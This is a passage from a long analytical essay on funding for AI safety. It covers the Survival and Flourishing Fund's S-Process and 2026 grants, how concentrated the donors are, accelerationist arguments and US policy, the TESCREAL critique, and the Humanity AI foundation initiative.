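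The double counting between funders seems to matter less. In 2025, for example, Coefficient promised BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot's own grants have a separate entry in the bulletin. Manifund thinks these overlaps don't change the overall picture.

### How the S-Process turns judgements into grants

Most funders don't explain in detail how they choose between applicants. SFF does, and its method, the S-Process (short for "simulation process"), has also influenced newer funders such as Lightcone Commons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* and its Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) results describe these steps:

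1. The funders choose between four and twelve evaluators, called recommenders, to read the applications.
2. Each recommender enters a marginal value function for each applicant. This is a curve giving the value of the next dollar at every level of funding, and it usually falls as the applicant's most urgent needs are met.
3. The funders enter similar functions for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs.
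4. A program lets the recommenders take turns. On each turn it gives the next slice of money to the applicant that the recommender's own functions rate highest.
5. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and change their functions, and the program recalculates the grants until the last meeting.
6. The funders make final adjustments. They can reject any recommendation or make grants of their own.

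Suppose that two recommenders, Ruth and Omar, each direct $200,000 in slices of $100,000. They score the value of the first, second and third slice for three applicants:

| Applicant | Ruth | Omar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 7, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 3.5, 1 |
| Policy group | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 7, 2 | 5, 3.5, 1 |
| Training course | 6, 5, 1 | 6, 5, 1 | 6, 5, 1 |

Ruth's first slice goes to the laboratory and Omar's to the policy group. On Ruth's second turn, another slice for the laboratory scores 7 and a first slice for the course scores 6, so the laboratory gets that slice too. Omar's second slice goes to the policy group for the same reason. The laboratory and the policy group get $200,000 each, and the course gets nothing, even though it is the only applicant that both recommenders like. If the program had followed the average scores, the course would have received $200,000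 and the other two $100,000 each.

The funders can also see how the grants would change if they trusted one recommender more. If Ruth directed $300,000 and Omar $100,000, the laboratory would still get $200,000, while the policy group and the course would get $100,000 each.

SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. This protects unusual ideas that a committee might reject, but it also means that one mistaken recommender can get a bad project funded. Recommenders who object can publicly disown a grant, but that doesn't stop the payment.

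The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) later added a partial correction, which its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) calls the "Synthetic Mean Recommender". This simulated evaluator uses the average of everyone's functions, so in the example above it would give its first $100,000 to the course. The 2025 results show how much the two approaches can differ. Of the $1.61 million recommended for MIRI, $1.56 million came from one group of three recommenders and none came from the simulated average. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the average.

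### The fund's 2026 round

In 2026, as in the year before, the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its recommenders into three tracks. It estimated a budget of $10–20 million for the Main Track and $2–4 million for each of the more specialised Freedom and Fairness tracks. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder.

The round's recommendations totaled $63.13 million across 115 grants, more than twice the upper end of the combined estimate. Manifund reports that Tallinn is providing $34.10 million of this and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The Freedom Track accounted for $31.22 million, nearly eight times its upper estimate. The Main Track accounted for $13.49 million, the Synthetic Mean Recommender for $10.40 million and the Fairness Track for $8.02 million.

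The track totals show who recommended the grants, which can be quite different from what the grants are for, so they don't establish that the donors decided to spend half their money on freedom. The Freedom Track also exceeded its estimate in 2025, when it recommended $13.99 million against the same estimate of $2–4 million. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund figures, only $1.11 million that year went to applications aimed at freedom alone, and another $10.71 million went to applications aimed at both freedom and fairness. In 2026, as in 2025, recommenders in every track could consider the same eligible applications. The large total may mean that the funders trusted the Freedom Track's recommenders more, or that those recommenders found more projects worth funding.

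Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, declined to handle some grants that evaluators had recommended. In September its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI.

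Part of the confusion was about nine outside organisations that SFC had asked for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. SFC's early messages led evaluators to think this panel could veto grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the panel's opinions were never binding, and Ashkie took responsibility for the mistake. Even so, SFC picked the members from organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, and five of the nine are anonymous. Applicants may reasonably worry that a competitor for the same money has advised against them.

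SFF published its recommendations on September 30. Three days later it withdrew the one for John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, because of his public statements. SFF had also supported his work in 2025, when recommenders from two tracks backed him. Before the withdrawal, it had paid him a smaller, faster grant, but the funders refused to pay the rest. SFF's explanation did not mention the quality of his research, so this is an unusually clear case of a funder's values overriding its evaluators' choice.

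### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient provided about 72% of the 2025 total in Manifund's table and is expected to provide 54% of the 2026 total. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Tuna and Moskovitz, and Moskovitz is now also funding nearly half of SFF's main round and part of Lightcone Commons' first round. The number of funds has therefore grown faster than the number of independent fortunes behind them.

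A field in this position is vulnerable if one donor changes its mind or loses its money, as FTX's grantees discovered. It may also become intellectually narrow. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and say that Open Philanthropy's money let the organization express its strategic preferences throughout the field.

Small donors do little to offset the influence of large ones. One fund open to the public, run by Longview Philanthropy, raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each. SFF's main 2026 round was 42 times as large and had two donors. Longview is now closing the public fund.

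The funders have tried several remedies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) included about $9.7 million in matching pledges in its 2025 recommendations, which recipients could collect only by raising money from others. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists additional grants for other donors to consider. Coefficient is looking for partners who can give more than $250,000 a year. The Astralis Foundation pools money from over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

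Lightcone Commons deals with the related problem that each donor would rather wait for someone else to pay. When two of its funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total giving in that round. If one is giving $10 million and the other $5 million, they pay $200,000 and $100,000 towards a $300,000 project. This makes it easier for a new donor to join without paying a large share of the costs.

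Delegation is the more interesting reply, because Tallinn and Moskovitz let people with different opinions direct their money. But they choose those people, decide how much each of them directs, and keep the final say. The growth of other funders is better protection, if the expected figures for 2026 are right. Without Coefficient, the field would still have about $850 million, more than its total in 2025. However, nearly a third of that would come from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, one of the companies that safety researchers need to scrutinise.

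### Estimates that nobody can check

The calculation that found safety work so cost-effective assumed a 5% risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and forecasters with strong track records to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The specialists' median answer was 3% and the forecasters' was 0.38%. With the other numbers unchanged, saving a life would cost about $210 using the specialists' estimate and $1,650 using the forecasters'. Both are still below the usual figures for malaria charities, so even an eightfold disagreement about the risk wouldn't change which costs less.

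The guess about tractability matters more. If a 1% increase in resources solved a hundred times less of the problem than the example assumed, each life would cost $12,500 even at a 5% risk. Nobody has the data to rule this out. As Campos and Schiff point out, an extinction happens at most once, and if it doesn't happen, donors will struggle to tell whether their grants prevented it. Environmental funders can measure water quality or carbon dioxide, but safety funders have to use indirect signs of success, and their choice of signs depends on the same theories they want to test. For example, a company's adoption of a new safety test shows that the grant had some effect, but not how much safer anyone is.

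Work meant to prevent catastrophe could even make it more likely. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure closed one of its main programmes partly because it was unsure whether the programme had done more to help safety or to speed up AI.

Supporters can fairly reply that refusing to fund safety research also depends on a guess, that the research wouldn't work, and that uncertainty alone is no reason to spend nothing. But when the stakes are this high, almost any project can look worthwhile if someone gives it a tiny chance of success. The framework is therefore more useful for justifying some spending to prevent catastrophe than for deciding how much to spend or which projects to fund. Given this uncertainty, it seems sensible to spread money across several theories, as the S-Process tends to do, provided that the recommenders don't all share the same mistaken assumptions.

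### Whether the field is still neglected

Neglectedness has changed more than any other part of the argument. Manifund's total for 2026 is about 3.2 times its total for 2025. If importance and tractability stayed the same, an extra dollar would now do less than a third as much good as it did a year earlier, and the cost of saving a life in the example would rise from $125 to about $400. Only part of the increase in Manifund's total is an artefact of how it had to count.

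Anyone using the framework should also count all work on the problem, including that of company safety teams and government programmes, because philanthropic totals alone make the field look more neglected than it is. The size of this error depends on what companies would do without the donors. A company team that makes products reliable may not study the questions donors prefer.

The funders' best answer is that the problem is growing too. To offset a 3.2-fold increase in funding, importance multiplied by tractability would have to grow by the same factor. More capable AI could raise importance because it may be more dangerous, and tractability because it gives researchers more realistic systems to study. Nobody has measured whether the increase is that large. Funders also point to neglected areas within the field. Astralis, for example, concentrates on AI safety capacity and international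 cooperation in Asia, including China, and on related work in Europe.

There is some evidence that good small projects still go unfunded. In 2026 a new programme called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and had $1 million to give. Its reviewers endorsed 91 projects, but the programme funded only 33. Funding all 91 at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $3 million, which is very little for the largest funders. The other projects seem to have gone unfunded more because they had no connection to a willing donor than because the field was short of money.

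Coefficient appears to have trouble finding enough organisations to fund. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new ones, with a list of ideas it wants someone to pursue. New organisations can seek between $200,000 and $2 million at first, and more than $200 million if they grow.

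## The view that faster progress does the most good

Accelerationists disagree with the safety donors about whether developing AI too quickly or too slowly would cause more deaths. They think faster technological progress is good in itself, or at least does the most good, so people who slow AI down are withholding cures and wealth from those who need them. The best-known accelerationists are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Several officials in the Trump administration, including the adviser David Sacks, make some of the same arguments without necessarily accepting the label.

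### Growth, central control and old scares

Andreessen (2023) argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he thinks only technology can keep growth going. He considers AI the most important technology because it could help with nearly every other problem. He expects it to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder".

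Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technologies create. The rest goes to society, so Andreessen calls innovation philanthropic by a ratio of about 50 to 1. The figure is a good reason to want more innovation, but it also supports the economists' complaint about markets, because inventors who keep so little will skip many projects that would benefit everyone else.

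Andreessen's distrust of central control comes from Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. A regulator who had to approve AI systems in advance would be guessing about uses that nobody had tried. Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under product liability, companies pay for the harm their products cause. This suits harms that a company can afford to pay for, but not the disasters that worry safety donors, such as human extinction, which would leave nobody to sue.

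The manifesto's main example of a harmful scare is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the United States built far fewer. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, which says to hold back a technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. He has a point, since air pollution from the coal plants that ran instead killed many people. But nuclear plants were also expensive to build. A list of false alarms is also a biased sample if it omits asbestos and leaded petrol, where the alarm was justified, and no list of past cases can include a technology that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to record it.

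The last argument for faster progress is rivalry between countries. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that technologically weak democracies lose to autocracies. In September 2026 Trump estimated that the United States was about a year ahead of China in AI, and used the lead to argue against heavy regulation (Mills, *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race*, 2026). He also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Rivalry is a strong argument against a slowdown that binds only one side. However, a country with a year's lead could spend several months on testing and still be ahead, and winning the race would not protect a country that lost control of its own AI.

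### What a year's delay would cost

Andreessen doesn't estimate how many deaths a delay would cause, but a rough calculation is easy. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 10% of those deaths, and a rule postponed all of that benefit by a year, about 6 million people would die who could have lived longer.

The calculation changes if the delay also makes it less likely that AI will kill all eight billion people:

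Expected lives saved by the delay = (8 billion × fall in the probability of extinction) − 6 million

The two sides balance when the probability falls by 0.075 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8 billion). If the delay reduces the risk by more than that, it saves lives on average. If it reduces the risk by less, speed saves more. The threshold rises with the benefits expected from AI:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Fall in extinction risk needed to balance them |
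|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 million | 0.0075 percentage points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.375 percentage points |

Changing the assumption about how much risk the delay would remove can therefore reverse the result. AI specialists in the 2022 survey gave a median extinction risk of 3%, and at that level a one-year delay would have to remove only a fortieth of the risk to justify losing 6 million lives. At the forecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it would have to remove about a fifth. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to remove almost all of the risk the forecasters estimated. Someone who accepts their estimate and expects medical benefits that large therefore has good reason to favour speed.

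A delay also reduces the risk only if people use the time well. Researchers might spend the year developing better tests and safeguards. But if companies made the same mistakes a year later, or a less careful rival took the lead, the delay would lead to deaths without reducing the risk, however dangerous AI was.

The example doesn't count years of life, which would favour caution because many of the 6 million would be old, or future generations, which would favour it much more. It also leaves out higher incomes and other benefits, which would favour speed. The delay it assumes is longer than in some proposals. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. Even if that postponed every benefit by 90 days, a fall in risk of less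 than 0.02 percentage points would be enough to offset the delay in the 10% case.

### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced a movement named effective accelerationism, or e/acc (*Tech Strikes Back*, The New Atlantis). The user was Guillaume Verdon, who had worked on quantum computing and AI at Google X and later founded Extropic, a computing start-up (Lonsdale, *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*). Andreessen put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle (404 Media), and his manifesto lists Beff Jezos first among its "patron saints".

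In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon, writing as beff, argues from physics that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture more usable energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are increasingly effective ways of doing so. He concludes that accelerationists should follow the "will of the universe" by helping this process along. A reader replied by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. The reply works because even a real physical tendency wouldn't establish what is worth wanting.

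A second argument, about variety, doesn't depend on the physics. Verdon borrows it from the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Suppose that half of a group of equally large companies double in size every year and the other half stay the same, so that the average company grows by 50%. After a year the fast growers make up two-thirds of the total, so the group grows by 67% in the second year. If every company had grown by 50% a year, the group's growth rate would have stayed at 50%. Verdon concludes that regulation slows progress by making companies more alike. The weakness of this argument is that selection favors whatever grows, and a company can grow by harming other people.

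Verdon and Andreessen also want different futures. Andreessen insists that the machines work for people. Verdon has no particular loyalty to biological life and expects intelligence to move into other materials so that it can spread to the stars.

### Venture capital and election money

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral. It has also made grants to developers of open-source AI tools without taking a stake in their work. The firm still promotes the manifesto. In January 2026 it reposted Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), a conversation about the manifesto, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

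The two founders also gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on US elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the network's largest donors. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation, with one national set of AI rules that would override state laws. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

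The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and ran for Congress. In the June 2026 Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence that voters favored acceleration.

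Both networks then became more cautious. Using federal records, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest investment in a competitive November race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, also failed. The same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

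### US policy, from the Action Plan to the Accord

Accelerationists have had more success with the White House. The July 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing regulations and for considering a state's approach to AI in federal funding decisions, so a state that regulated AI strictly could lose money, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. But the plan also prioritized evaluations, biosecurity and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model), which safety donors also fund.

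In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, though Mills reports that California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois continued with theirs. A June 2026 order again included a promise to reduce burdensome regulation, but also set up a voluntary process for testing advanced models. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* calls this a "landmark shift toward caution" and links it to worries about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks.

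Trump's public statements became less cautious in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. He said that a strong, smart president was the only "guardrail" AI needed (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). Sacks told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

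On September 29, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", which is weaker than legally binding. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The administration accepted that advanced AI needs checks but left the companies to run them.

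### Belief and returns

Most of the people who pay to promote acceleration would also profit from it. Andreessen's firm owns stakes in AI companies, Brockman runs an AI company, and Verdon founded a company that makes computing hardware. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* argues that effective altruism and effective accelerationism both put a thin layer of philosophy over Silicon Valley's usual impulses. Andreessen might not mind the accusation much, because he thinks markets do good whatever the motives of the people in them. He quotes Adam Smith on the butcher who provides our dinner out of self-interest.

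Belief and the pursuit of returns are easier to tell apart when they favour different investments. One example is Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 investment in Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that says it will release no product until it has built a safe superintelligence. A year earlier, Andreessen had published a manifesto that listed "existential risk" among the names for a campaign against technology. An investor looking for talented founders would be more likely to make that investment than one following the manifesto.

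Leading the Future's position on state laws is harder to reconcile with the value accelerationists place on variety. They might be expected to welcome fifty states trying fifty sets of rules, but the group wants one set nationwide. Its supporters can reply that a company selling nationwide has to follow the strictest state's rules, so the states aren't running separate experiments. That is reasonable, but a large company would want a single set of rules even if it didn't share the accelerationists' philosophy. The open-source grants look more like conviction, since the firm gets no shares in return, but free tools also reduce costs for the start-ups it owns.

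### The charge that safety donors buy regulation

Accelerationists suspect the other side of mixed motives too. Sacks calls Amodei's proposals for mandatory audits and risk assessments "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million would need twice its revenue.

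Critics also make the broader charge that safety donors have bought influence in Washington. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Tallinn and Moskovitz were also early investors in Anthropic, so some funders of safety advocacy have had a financial interest in a company that might benefit from the resulting rules.

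In September 2026 the Trump administration ran a pro-AI meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to Gold (2026) in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that David Sacks suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had prompted new calls for AI rules, was "orchestrated". Critics of the campaign called it a distraction from growing public concern about AI, according to Forlini (2026) in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

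Amodei answers the charge of capture by arguing that voluntary restraint doesn't bind competitors: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Anthropic has made some sacrifices without being legally required to, including delaying the training of its next model by six weeks. It also barred Public First's associated nonprofit from spending Anthropic's donations on elections, although Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

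Lawmakers could solve much of the fixed-cost problem by exempting small developers. But safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and modify to remove the safeguards. An exemption would protect start-ups but leave that risk in place, so Sacks has identified a real trade-off even if he is wrong about Amodei's motives.

The capture theory also does not easily explain Leading the Future. If strict rules helped large AI companies in general, OpenAI's president and investors would have little reason to spend millions opposing them. The rules could still help Anthropic. Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Karpf concludes, contrary to Sacks, that the industry should have less power to regulate itself.

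### Speeding up defence first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a middle position in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but he thinks people should be unusually careful with AI because it could become more capable than they are. He proposes d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised" and "democratic".

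Better air filters and faster vaccines, for example, would make a pandemic less dangerous whether it came from nature or from a terrorist with an AI model. Software with fewer security holes would protect against hackers of every kind. People could adopt these technologies without giving a government or company much more power. This matters to Buterin because he fears a dictatorship with advanced AI as well as AI that nobody controls. A funder who took his advice would judge a project by whether it helps defenders more than attackers, not simply by whether it is fast or cautious.

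The Stanford Review describes a related idea from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who rejects an indefinite moratorium but wants a rapid, large-scale effort to keep AI under human control. Both proposals would fund neglected work that accelerationists and safety donors could each support.

Buterin's test is hardest to apply to general-purpose AI, because a model that finds security holes can help someone repair or exploit them. When he returned to the problem in January 2025, he suggested making AI developers and users legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he suggested giving international bodies a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, which few accelerationists would accept.

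## The view that public needs should set the agenda

Andreessen trusts markets to choose AI's direction, while the largest safety donors rely on their own judgement and that of evaluators they appoint. Many AI ethics researchers, trade unions and charitable foundations object to both approaches. They think research should be accountable to the people it affects, including workers, students, artists and people who claim benefits. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are two of the best-known academics who hold this view.

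One argument for letting public needs set the agenda is fairness. An employer can replace software that screens job applicants badly, but an applicant it wrongly rejects can't, and may never find out why they were rejected. The software company therefore has more reason to please employers than applicants. Another argument is that the people affected by a system often notice its faults before its designers do. Many people also want more control over AI's role in their lives, including 55% of US adults in a Pew survey cited in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

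Majority voting alone would not meet these concerns. If new software sped up benefit decisions for 98% of claimants but wrongly rejected the other 2%, most claimants might vote to keep it. Supporters of this view therefore tend to give extra weight to the people a system harms most, but somebody still has to decide who those people are. Future generations, who matter a great deal to some safety donors, can't take part.

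### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres argue in a 2024 paper that safety donors and accelerationists belong to the same intellectual family, despite their quarrels. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym of seven movements:

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to greatly extend their lives and abilities |
| Extropianism | An early form of organised transhumanism, committed to perpetual progress and self-transformation |
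| Singularitarianism | Technological progress will soon outrun human understanding, perhaps because AI improves itself |
| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humans will merge with technology and spread through space |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better, the aim of a community around Eliezer Yudkowsky's website LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can |
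| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

According to Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres draw on writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on money and connections, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They begin with the eugenicists who followed Francis Galton and wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Some of these eugenicists also promoted transhumanism, whose later supporters hoped to make the improvements through genetic engineering and computers. Gebru and Torres connect this history to the companies now trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

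Gebru and Torres think the seven movements share a hope that technology will create a paradise and a fear that the same technology will cause an apocalypse. Both make AGI seem like the most important project in the world. Torres explained the connection to general readers in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. People who expect AI to kill everyone agree about what is at stake with people who want to build it as fast as possible, even though they disagree about the odds. Gebru and Torres also accuse the movements of inheriting eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ and some of their prejudices.

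Gebru and Torres argue that researchers should build systems with well-defined purposes because nobody can adequately test an AGI for safety. Engineers can test a translation program because they know what it is supposed to do, but nobody can list everything an AGI is supposed to do. Gebru and Torres have a point, since a general model that passes a thousand tests may still fail in the next situation. But testers can check a general model for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, without knowing all its uses. The argument about testing also doesn't depend on the history, since it would apply equally to an AGI whose builders had never heard of transhumanism.

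### What the ancestry explains

Several of the historical links are well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both did much to popularise the fear of uncontrollable AI, were part of the extropian movement. Bostrom once sent its mailing list a racist email about intelligence and later apologised for it. Ben Goertzel, another former extropian, gave AGI its name. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

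These connections are most useful for explaining how the first AGI companies began. When DeepMind started in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, neither had a product to sell, and some of their backers had unusual beliefs about what AI would become. The billions invested later are easier to explain without those beliefs. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but considers the TESCREAL ideologies just as important. That is hard to establish without some idea of how much the two companies would have invested if nobody there had held such views.

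Inferring people's motives from the history of their ideas is also risky. Galton coined the word "eugenics", but he also developed correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in software. People can use a method or hold a belief without sharing the purpose of those who first promoted it. To show that eugenic ideas still drive AGI research, Gebru and Torres need evidence about the people doing it now. They have some, including prejudiced statements by prominent figures, but they acknowledge that not everyone trying to build AGI shares the ideologies.

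The label is also loosely defined. Truthdig first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven movements, and later as anyone linked to more than one. Under the second, much broader definition, an effective altruist who donates to malaria charities and also takes a longtermist interest in future generations would count, even if they found the idea of merging with machines repulsive.

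The label "TESCREAL" is too broad to help much in predicting which research someone will fund. It covers both Tallinn, who wants speed limits for AI, and Andreessen, who compares some delays in AI development to murder. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Yet even Andreessen and Verdon disagree about whether machines should keep working for people.

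Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the most detailed reply, appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders may find strange, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the world will soon change enormously. Brennan compares them to Democrats and Republicans, who disagree about most policies but would both seem like believers in liberal democracy to a medieval peasant. Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat people who share the premises of a debate as if they shared a whole ideology. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the same complaint, saying, "I've never in my life met a cosmist."

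Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, and someone who doesn't will have the opposite priorities. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, agree that the chance of losing control of AI is one of the main points in dispute, but think values differ too. Safety researchers tend to want the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including people not yet born, while ethics researchers more often prioritize people who are already badly off.

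Suppose that one grant would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, saving 800 of today's eight billion people on average. Another grant of the same size would stop a faulty computer system from cutting off benefits to 5,000 poor families. Someone who counts only the total benefit would probably choose the first grant, while someone who puts the worst-off first might choose the second, even if they accepted the same numbers. But if the first grant lowered the risk by only one in ten billion, it would save less than one life on average, and both people would probably choose the second. Evidence could therefore end many disputes like this, but only if it brought the two sides' estimates of the risk much closer together.

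### Forums, forecasts and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues make a narrower argument about AI safety that doesn't depend on its ancestry. They describe the field as an epistemic community, which is a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. To see how the group forms and keeps going, they analysed four of its activities:

- **Online community-building.** Web forums and career advice bring in new people and tell them which problems matter.
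- **Forecasting.** Members turn their expectations about future AI into dates and probabilities.
- **Safety research.** Papers turn the community's concerns into technical problems.
- **Prize competitions.** Sponsors offer money for work on questions they have chosen.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, and decides to work on the risks of AI. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers from the same forums. Such people now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas reach many people who have never visited its websites.

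This is a plausible account of how a small field gained so much influence. The worry it raises about circularity is also reasonable, since members of the same community may write the forecasts, cite them in papers and judge the prizes. However, Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only the safety community, and without a comparison with AI ethics researchers, it is hard to say whether safety researchers are unusually insular. Some insularity is normal in a new field, because few outsiders know enough to review the work.

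People in AI safety have replied mainly to the broader charge that ideology has corrupted their field. They argue, as Bristow and colleagues report, that preventing an AI disaster is worthwhile whatever else its supporters believe. They also complain that critics often insult them instead of answering them, and that some dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect", a description that looks less accurate now. Ethics researchers, in turn, say that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, and that safety researchers have belittled their expertise. Some safety researchers deny that funding is so unequal.

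Even so, both groups distrust the companies' promises of responsibility and support many of the same regulations, and some of their organisations now campaign together. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, has endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA as well as the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. A co-founder of the Future of Life Institute also helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations. The coalition objects that a "handful of corporations" is deciding how AI works and who benefits from it, an objection that unions and safety campaigners can share even if they disagree about the risk of extinction.

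### What Humanity AI pays for

The largest funding effort based on this view is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations announced in October 2025. They include the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla foundations and the Omidyar Network. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, they plan to spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, work and security. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them".

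That is an average of $100 million a year, about an eighteenth of what Manifund expects philanthropies to give to AI safety in 2026. Much of it will come through the ten foundations' separate grant programmes, so outsiders will struggle to tell how much the foundations would have given to similar causes anyway. In May 2026 the shared fund, which is easier to follow, awarded its first $8 million and set aside another $10 million for an open competition. Together these sums are less than 4% of the promised total.

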